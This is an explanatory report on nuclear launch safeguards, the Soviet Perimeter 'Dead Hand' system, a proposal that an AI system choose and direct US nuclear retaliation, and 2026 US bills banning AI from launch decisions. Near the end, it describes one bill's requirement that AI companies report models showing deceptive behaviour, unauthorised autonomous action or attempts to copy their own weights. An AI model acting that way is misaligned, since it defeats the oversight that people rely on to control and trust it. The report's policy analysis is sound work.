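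Officials have sometimes improvised their own checks on a president's launch order. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if President Nixon ordered a launch. Around the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if such an order came. Neither instruction had clear legal force, and officers could have ignored them.

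### Recorded lapses

In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed. Several teams were supposed to check the missiles, and all of them missed the warheads. Custody of the warheads failed, but the codes and switches still protected against a detonation. The incident is a good example of errors that are not independent, because a team is less likely to look closely if it assumes the previous team already has.

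In 2014 the Air Force found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their proficiency tests, and suspended dozens of them from duty. The two-person rule depends on each officer being able to recognise the other's mistakes, but officers who had copied the same answers might have had the same gaps in their knowledge.

Records cited by Blair list nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. The incidents range from mechanical failures to deliberate violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how close anyone came to an unauthorised launch.

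Presidents' authentication cards have also gone missing. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his card inside, and the FBI later found it in the rubbish. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. Someone who found a card could not have launched a weapon with it alone, but might have had a better chance of impersonating the president.

### British, Russian and Chinese practice

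Britain relies on people acting in pairs. Two officers at the Northwood headquarters authenticate the prime minister's order, and two people authenticate it again at each later stage. On the submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger. British submarines have no permissive action links. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that the locks are unnecessary because so many people have to act together. Without them, Britain has to trust the crew more, but a submarine can act on the prime minister's letter if no government survives.

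Russia has a two-person rule throughout its chain of command, and Lewis and Tertrais include it among the countries known to have permissive action links. At least until the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had to send two different codes. Outsiders have not established whether the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff can block the president. If either can, Russia has a check by a second official that the United States lacks.

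Less is public about China. Lewis and Tertrais describe two-person rules as common in nuclear chains of command, but their list of countries known to have permissive action links contains only the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan. China's absence may simply reflect its secrecy.

### What digital modernisation changes

The United States is replacing many parts of its NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wiese reports that officers who handle the Minuteman codes call the equipment's age "protection through antiquity". New systems can have better encryption, but they will have less of that protection because they have more software and connections.

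The Department of Defense now requires protection against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". The armed services must certify software before using it in nuclear operations, evaluate it throughout its life, and watch for tampering in the supply chain. The policy defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without a guarantee that it won't happen.

The two-person rule is also harder to apply to software. An officer can see a colleague open a panel or reach for a key, but neither can see an altered line of code in the program that runs both their screens. The equivalent would be to have two qualified people review every change separately. If both reviewers used the same AI tool to find faults, a flaw in the tool could mislead them, and the risk would move back towards the bottom of the table. A sealed card and a mechanical key would still work if the software around them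 failed, which is a good reason to keep them in the new systems.

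## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and later proposals

The codes and locks that prevent an unauthorised launch also mean that if a surprise attack killed everyone who could give a valid order, nobody could use the surviving missiles. One remedy is automated retaliation, in which a system sends the launch order, or lets others send it, once certain conditions hold.

The best-known example of automated retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system that many people in the West call the Dead Hand. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) traces its design to the 1970s, and *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot) dates its entry into service to 1985.

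### How Perimeter worked

The main accounts describe roughly the same five steps:

1. In a crisis, the Soviet General Staff turned the system on by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message included part of the codes that unlock the missiles. At other times the system was off.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes of light, radiation and sudden jumps in air pressure.
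3. If the sensors found these signs, the system checked its communication links with the General Staff. If a link still worked and there were no more signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because someone was presumably alive to give orders. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* gives these times.
4. If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a bunker.
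5. The officers launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters. For about half an hour the rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the launch order and the unlock codes.

The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, described the fourth step in a 2009 interview with Daily Kos. Three or four officers sat in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They could launch if they answered yes to all three questions on a checklist: whether the system was switched on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

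Blair says the missiles, including the mobile ones on trucks, would then have fired without any help from their local crews.

American intelligence tracked a test of the system on 13 November 1984, apparently without understanding it at the time. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to a long-range missile, which flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. The missile launched 40 minutes after the command rocket.

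This is good evidence that the radio links and rockets worked. It provides little evidence about the earlier steps, because there was no nuclear explosion for the sensors to detect and the General Staff was alive and taking part.

### Who made the final decision

Accounts differ on how much the system left to people. Blair, who interviewed some of its designers and operators, wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Hoffman describes a larger role for the officers, who had to judge whether the three conditions were true. He also says that the Soviets planned a version with no officers but dropped it because they thought it too risky. Hoffman calls only this abandoned version the Dead Hand, while most other writers use "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" for the same system, which explains some of the confusion.

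Two Soviet insiders contradict each other more directly. Both spoke to researchers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon contractor's study that the National Security Archive later published. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, said in December 1992 that a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, without anyone needing to push a button.

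Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told the researchers that the system existed.

Surikov's version is probably more accurate. He was describing the failure of his own project, he named the people involved, and his account matches Hoffman's. Korobushin may have been speaking imprecisely about the command rockets, which did launch other missiles automatically. But both records are summaries the researchers wrote from notes, and no public design document settles the question.

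Even if officers stayed in the bunker, they may not have been much of a check. Thompson (2009), in *Wired*, points out that such an officer would be alone underground with a checklist and evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. He asked Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, what he would do. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

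### Whether Perimeter still works

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise the system and keep it ready. In 2009 Yarynich told Thompson that upgrades were continuing. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a later Russian news report, apparently from 2018, about an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general who was chief of staff of the same forces in the 1990s. The news report's headline says that Perimeter "has been modernized".

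Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, told President Trump during an online quarrel in July 2025 to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

Medvedev's remark was a taunt and gives no information about the equipment. Karakaev's and Yesin's statements carry more weight because both men had held senior posts in the missile forces. But a country that wants to deter an attack has good reason to say that its retaliation system works, whether or not it does. Perimeter probably survives in some form. It is much less clear whether officers still make the last decision, or what has replaced the Soviet sensors and radios. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI. But the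 Soviet design needed only fixed rules, and no Russian official has publicly confirmed this change.

### The American rockets and delegation in advance

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order. From the late 1960s until 1991, the Air Force's Emergency Rocket Communications System consisted of a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In a war, a crew would have recorded the order and launched a missile, which would have repeated the recording to American forces for up to half an hour.

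Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union developed a "similar but better system" in 1977. He described the American system as a flying command centre that used a recording of the president's voice, so he may have confused the rockets with American command aircraft.

The American rockets solved only the problem of broken communications. They had no sensors to detect an attack and no rule for launching when the leadership went silent. Someone with the authority still had to give the order, and the missile crews who received it still had to turn their keys.

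The United States prepared for a dead or unreachable president by giving commanders authority in advance, as in Eisenhower's instructions of 1959. Blair calls this an American version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people. Commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which were much the same conditions as Perimeter required.

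A general with delegated authority can call another base, ask what exploded, and decide to wait, but he can also panic or disobey. Perimeter reduced that risk by withholding authority from its officers until the sensors indicated an attack and the communication links had gone dead. It also left the officers with little to do except confirm what the equipment showed.

### How automated retaliation might prevent a war

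The best argument for Perimeter is that it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union leaned towards striking first in a crisis because well-informed leaders did not believe that their missiles and communications could survive an American attack well enough to retaliate effectively. Korobushin denied any intention to strike first and said the plan was to launch once radar had confirmed an American attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site.

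On either account, a leader who saw a warning had to act quickly or risk losing the ability to act. With Perimeter, the leader could turn the system on and wait. If the warning was false, the sensors would detect no explosions, and the officers in the bunker would never receive authority to launch. If it was true, the Soviet Union would retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, both said that Perimeter was meant to let leaders wait. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying the system was there to cool down "all these hotheads". Yarynich told Thompson that it took "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military.

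Perimeter also used better evidence than a warning satellite does. Sunlight on clouds can look like a missile launch to a satellite, but it does not produce the ground shocks or radiation that Perimeter's sensors were built to detect. None of the four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 would have met Perimeter's conditions.

The argument holds even if the enemy doesn't know about the system, because it concerns the leader's own fears. On deterring the enemy, War on the Rocks cites the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that retaliates automatically. The more automatic the box is, the less an enemy gains by testing its owner's nerve, but this works only if the enemy knows about the box. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) notes that the same mistake makes the doomsday machine useless in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

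A leader might still have preferred to launch early, since Perimeter could fire only the missiles that survived an attack. No public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader deciding to wait because of Perimeter. The argument that it encouraged leaders to wait rests on what a sensible leader ought to do and on claims by people who built or admired the system.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

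One objection to Perimeter is that nobody could undo a mistake. Once the command rockets began broadcasting launch orders, missiles would launch without any action by crews, who might have hesitated, and nobody would be left with the authority to stop them.

Perimeter's conditions could also be met without an all-out attack. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident, a terrorist group or a limited strike, would set off the sensors and might also cut the links to the General Staff, so the two tests are less independent than they look. The response would still have been to launch every remaining missile. When the researchers asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was off except in a crisis. Keeping it off greatly reduces the time in which something can go wrong, but a limited strike or a damaged communications link is most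 likely during a crisis.

Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* each year that the system orders a launch by mistake, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in 40 years, about as long as Perimeter has existed, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰

| Chance of a false launch order each year | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 18% |
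| 1 in 100 | 33% |

Nobody knows the real figure, but a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 could arise if leaders turned the system on once a decade on average, with a 1% chance of a false order each time. To keep the 40-year risk below 1%, the yearly risk must be below about 1 in 4,000. Engineers could hardly demonstrate that by testing, because the system has spent so little time switched on in real crises. The risk also grows if other countries build similar systems. With four, each with an independent yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the 40-year risk is about 15%.

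The stabilising argument could still hold despite these numbers, because a country without Perimeter also runs a risk that its leader will launch on a false warning. Suppose that risk is 3 in 1,000 each year, and that Perimeter cuts it to 1 in 1,000 while adding a risk of 1 in 1,000 of its own. The total risk over 40 years then falls from 11% to 8%. If leaders would have waited anyway, Perimeter only adds risk. The case for Perimeter therefore depends on how tempted leaders are to launch early, which is very hard to measure.

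### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin, specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States might need its own automated system. Their main concern was that Russian and Chinese cruise missiles that are hard to detect, and hypersonic weapons that fly very fast on unpredictable paths, could leave a president at most six minutes to respond. An enemy who thought the Americans could not respond in time might be tempted to attack.

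Lowther and McGiffin considered three other solutions and saw serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own weapons close to Russia and China, so that those countries had just as little time to respond and might agree to arms control.

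Under their fourth option, the president would approve responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and direct forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that AI has many failures and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through practice, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chose. Field nevertheless thinks they clearly favoured the AI option. They later published a second article arguing that the need had grown.

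Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while the proposed American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so it would lose Perimeter's main protection against false alarms. In the earlier example, two independent sensors still produced about eight false double alarms each century. Without a further check, a system that responded automatically would launch after each one.

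O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, also rejects the claim about time. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over long distances, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but could hardly reach the American nuclear forces' headquarters in Nebraska. For decades, submarines near the coast have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. O'Brien thinks Russia is building these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

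He also doubts that an AI system could cope with the unreliable information it would receive. A Go program has the exact position of every piece, but in a real crisis an enemy would first feed false data to American sensors, then start destroying the sensors and the communications networks. Designers could make the system tolerant of missing data, but O'Brien asks how it would then be any better than the people it replaced.

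Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the aircraft experiments on automation bias, told Field that the United States does not need to respond within minutes because its forces can retaliate after a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin answer that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, which would kill many Americans and perhaps the country's leaders. That is true, but an automatic launch would not save those people either, since it would not stop missiles already in flight. Its benefit depends almost entirely on deterring an attack.

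The defence analyst Peter Singer told Motherboard that the article had some good ideas, such as spending more on reconnaissance, but that others crossed into "bad science fictionland". There are also cheaper ways to protect the chain of command. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications links, British-style letters of last resort for submarine captains, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

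### A survey on automated nuclear threats

Perimeter and the American proposal are both defensive, but a government could also automate its weapons to force concessions from a rival. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) start from the problem that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be nearly suicidal. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, which will follow its program even when a person would back down. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

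They tested the idea on members of the British public and British MPs. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

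Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, which measures how credible they found the threat. They also said whether they would support an attack, which measures how willing they were to back down.

| Participants | Number | Effect on credibility | Effect on willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, September 2023 | 800 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Strong opposition to attacking rose from 10.9% to 20% |
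| Public, February 2024 | About 1,060 | Higher | No statistically significant effect |
| MPs, October 2024 | 117 | None found (about 39% in both versions) | Support for attacking fell by about 9 points |

The second public survey used milder wording that no longer told people a computer would make the final decision, because an automated system might have an override. In the first survey, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, but the MPs saw no such difference.

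The MPs' results matter most because MPs are closer to real decision-makers, but these results only partly fit the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Automation made the MPs more reluctant to attack, but they didn't find the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Each MP also read both versions, so some may have reacted to the obvious contrast between them.

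In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the same two researchers write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents readier to back down. The MPs were readier to back down, but they did not find the automated threats more credible. The experiment also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and an enemy who suspected a bluff might react differently.

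### Why a state might break the human-only rule

Even modest effects like these give a government a reason to abandon human control. The threat is stronger because no person can stop it, so a state cannot get the full benefit while keeping its promise that a human will decide. The temptation would be greatest in a crisis the state was losing, when promises about AI might seem unimportant.

A government could also bluff by announcing an automated system while secretly keeping an override. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even uncertainty about whether such a system is active could make a threat more credible. The bluffing state would still be following the human-only rule, but nobody outside could tell, and its rivals might automate their own forces in response.

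A second motive for automating retaliation is fear of losing the ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident that their weapons would survive an attack. By that logic, the United States, with its submarines, has less reason to automate than a country whose small arsenal an enemy might destroy in one strike.

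Leaders also have strong reasons not to automate retaliation. They dislike giving up personal control, and an accident could destroy their own country. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the MPs' unchanged view of credibility limits the incentive somewhat. They think Russia is the most worrying case and write that it has made no pledge of human control, although the Arms Control Association counts a Russian statement among the existing promises.

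### Would Perimeter satisfy the rule?

In Hoffman's account, senior officers turned Perimeter on, and duty officers decided whether to fire the command rockets. Perimeter would therefore satisfy a rule that requires only that a human take part before a launch.

The answer changes if the person has to make a real judgement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, a human "in the loop" has historically meant a person who checks and analyses the information from the warning systems, deals with technical problems and makes the launch decision. Perimeter's duty officers could check whether the line was dead and whether the sensors had registered explosions. They probably could not find out who had attacked, how large the attack was, or whether anyone in authority was alive elsewhere. If Blair is right that the team only carried out mechanical procedures, nobody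 would have made a decision after the explosions.

Delegation in advance raises the same difficulty without any machine, as with the British prime minister's letters to submarine captains.

| Arrangement | What people decide beforehand | What sets it off | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American delegation to commanders | President allows certain commanders to retaliate | Major attack and no contact with the president | The commander and the launch crews |
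| British letters | Prime minister writes instructions | Loss of the government | The captain and crew |
| Perimeter with duty officers | General Staff turns the system on | Nuclear explosions and lost contact | The duty officers |
| Perimeter without officers (apparently rejected) | General Staff turns the system on | Nuclear explosions and lost contact | Nobody |
| Lowther and McGiffin's system | President approves a set of responses | Software's assessment of an incoming attack | Possibly the launch crews |

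A government could defend any of these by saying that a human made the decision, because a person chose the conditions. Even the fully automatic version of Perimeter would satisfy a human-only rule if turning on a switch counted as deciding to use nuclear weapons. To exclude it, the rule would have to require a decision after the attack, by someone who knows what has happened and is free to refuse. The British letters might meet that requirement if they left the choice to the captain. The version of Perimeter with officers would meet it only if they could do more than work through a checklist, and Yarynich, who knew the system well, could not say what he would have done in their place.

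## United States policy, law and bills on AI and nuclear launch

The wording of a human-only rule determines whether it would exclude a system like Perimeter. American officials and members of Congress have worded the rule in at least seven ways since 2022, and only one of those seven is a statute.

Four imagined systems make the texts easier to compare:

- The launch system sends the order to fire once certain conditions hold, without a fresh decision by the president.
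- The targeting program chooses the silos, bases and bunkers for a strike option, which a person later approves.
- The drafting program writes strike options and puts them in order for the president.
- The warning program reads sensor data and estimates the chance that an attack is real.

### The 2022 posture review and the Markey–Lieu bill

A Nuclear Posture Review sets out an administration's nuclear policy. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A later bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, quotes this commitment in its findings.

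This promise rules out the launch system and also applies to the other three. No later American text requires human involvement in each of those three so directly. But an officer who only passed on the warning program's estimate would satisfy the promise. The review is also only one administration's statement, and the next administration can drop it without asking Congress.

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, introduced a bill that would have barred the government from spending money on using an autonomous weapons system not subject to "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Unlike most texts on this subject, the bill defined the phrase, as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

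The launch system clearly fails that test. The targeting program probably passes, because the bill uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system: one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A program that proposes a list for officers to approve does not engage targets. The drafting and warning programs are even further from meeting the definition.

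The House version had 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. Congress never enacted the bill, although some websites describe it as law. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The entry also describes it as "proposed and/or enacted", which could mislead a quick reader.

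### Section 1638, the only one in force as law

Congress passed its first law on the subject in December 2024, as section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal 2025. The section declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps human judgement over critical decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons.

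The launch system would contradict this policy, while the warning program clearly complies with it. The targeting and drafting programs fall in between, because they influence the decision but leave a person to make it. Section 1638 is harder to undo than the posture review, since only Congress can repeal it, but it sets looser requirements for how a president gets information.

The NDAA for fiscal 2026 had nearly two dozen AI provisions. None of those described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) concerns nuclear launch, but one requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that could match people across most tasks, and to plan guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making". The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.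 Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the committee had met, and note that it has no staff or budget of its own.

### What the Trump administration has kept and changed

The Trump administration has kept the principle and reaffirmed it in May 2026, but it has changed the surrounding policy on military AI.

On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The new memorandum also ordered Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, or by early September. The directive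 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell said the update could be radical.

Hegseth had already argued in a January strategy memo on military AI in general that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. Few people at the Pentagon would apply that sentence to a launch order, but they might apply it to a tool that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners.

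Section 1638 still stands because a presidential memorandum can replace an earlier memorandum but cannot repeal a statute. The pressure for speed will therefore mostly affect the parts of the chain where the statute leaves the Pentagon free to use AI.

### The Anthropic dispute and three Senate bills

The 2026 bills grew partly out of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its technology for fully autonomous targeting or for spying on Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes". In March the Pentagon cut Anthropic off from government contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*.

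Neither of Anthropic's conditions was about nuclear weapons. But if AI companies have to accept every lawful use, only the law can prohibit a use. This gave senators a reason to change the law. A press release from Sen. Chris Coons's office, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), presents one of the bills as a response to the Pentagon's treatment of AI companies that insisted on safeguards.

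Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, S. 4113, on 17 March. It would ban the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The secretary of defense could waive the bill's restrictions on autonomous weapons, but not the nuclear ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed on 2 June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656. It has nearly the same launch ban and adds one on using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The drafting and warning programs remain legal under this bill, which explicitly lets AI support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations. However, its definition of "high-consequence" AI includes any designated use that relates to NC3. Before the Pentagon could deploy such a program:

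- an under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve it in writing
- the Pentagon would have to test it realistically, record its known weaknesses and prepare a fallback in case it failed
- the Armed Services Committees would have to receive 15 days' notice, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances

Gillibrand's bill is also the only one of the three that directly addresses misaligned AI. Companies that supply the Pentagon with the most advanced models would have to report newly discovered deceptive behaviour or unauthorised autonomous action within seven days. They would have 72 hours to report a model that tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. These reports could expose a dangerous warning program before a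 crisis, but only if the company noticed the behaviour.

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both Democrats, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, S. 4707, on 8 June. The bill would ban the use of autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allows it. Coons's office describes this as preventing the use of AI for "nuclear decision making", but the bill's text is narrower and would permit the targeting, drafting and warning programs.

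### How small differences in wording matter

The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills ban AI from the "execution" of a launch, while the Coons–Reed wording bans it from the "decision". Suppose a program decides that the country should retaliate and instructs officers to send the launch order, and the officers have been ordered to obey the program. People carry out every step of the launch, so a lawyer could argue that AI did not execute it. The Coons–Reed wording covers this case because the program made the decision.

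The Coons–Reed wording allows an AI system to convert the president's launch decision into a message and send it to the crews, because the system is executing the decision, not making it. The system might still alter the order, by mistake or on purpose. Banning AI from either deciding to launch or executing a launch would close both gaps and add only a few words.

The bills also differ on which technology they ban. Slotkin and Gillibrand would ban only "artificial intelligence", as a 2020 law defines it. The Coons–Reed bill would also ban "autonomy". The Soviet Perimeter system followed fixed rules about explosions and lost communications. The Pentagon could build something similar with ordinary software and argue that it was not banned because it was not AI. That argument would be much harder to make under the Coons–Reed bill.

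All three nuclear bans apply to using an AI launch system, but none mentions building one. Gillibrand's bill restricts developing, buying and fielding autonomous weapons as well as using them, and a launch system might count as an autonomous weapon. This matters because a launch system would sit idle for years before any launch. A government could build and test one, promise not to turn it on, and then come under great pressure to do so in a crisis.

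### The committee's text and the fiscal 2027 NDAA

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Liang reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the basic text. The draft bans the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting.

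The draft would also require the Pentagon to record AI failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. Its testing office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt. Liang points out that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Slotkin and Gillibrand both voted against it, but the NDAA covers the entire military, so their votes are not evidence of what they thought of the AI rules. The bill would stop AI from making the launch decision. But it also reinforces an existing ban on lowering the alert level of land-based missiles, and that alert level is one of the main reasons a president might have only minutes to decide.

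The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and requires the update to preserve human commanders' responsibility for the use of force.

The NDAA is one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential to pass each year, but the 2027 bill has moved slowly. On 23 July, supporters in the Senate withdrew the motion to begin considering it, according to BillTrack50 (2026). By 15 October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong AI rules in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). In mid-November, *Defense,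 2027*, a budget summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number. The launch ban therefore appeared to be only a proposal at that point, and negotiators for the two chambers could still change or remove it.

### The four systems under each text

| Text | Status | Launch system | Targeting program | Drafting program | Warning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
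| 2022 posture review | Policy | Forbids | Allows with human involvement | Allows with human involvement | Allows with human involvement |
| Markey–Lieu bill | Never enacted | Forbids funding | Probably allows | Allows | Allows |
| Section 1638 | Law | Contrary to policy | No clear ban | No clear ban | Allows |
| Slotkin's bill | Proposal | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposal | Forbids | Forbids | Allows with senior approval | Allows with senior approval |
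| Coons–Reed bill | Proposal | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Senate committee's text | Proposal | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Every text rules out the launch system, although a lawyer could dispute whether a few of them cover an unusual design. Only Gillibrand's bill forbids the targeting program, and no text forbids the other two. The proposals are therefore weakest on warnings and advice, where the danger is probably greatest.

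A program that a bill allows may still have to be reviewed. The Coons–Reed bill requires officials to check AI systems before development and again before use. Its exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that only scores warnings is not a weapon. But other passages apply the same checks to any AI capability. If Congress wants the Pentagon to review warning and drafting programs, naming them in the bill would be safer.

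Even Gillibrand's targeting ban has an uncertain boundary. If the program scores every possible target and an officer approves the top 50 without changes, the program has in practice selected the targets, even though on paper the officer selected them and the program only prioritised them, which the bill permits. A court or an inspector would need to know how often officers changed the list and what other evidence they had.

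### How Congress could enforce a ban

In a statement of policy, such as section 1638, Congress tells officials what it wants but sets no penalty for ignoring it. Such a statement can still have an effect, because military lawyers review new systems against it and officers can cite it when they object.

A funding ban has more force because federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available, and auditors can trace the spending. Markey and Lieu chose this method, but their ban applied to the money spent on using a launch system, and using one costs almost nothing compared with building it. Auditors would have had little to find before a system was used.

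The 2026 bills mostly use direct prohibitions. Slotkin's bill sets no penalty for violating its prohibitions. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked Responsible Statecraft what the point would be if offenders received only a reprimand. A penalty would hardly matter after a nuclear launch, but it would be more useful against officials who secretly connected AI to a launch system in peacetime.

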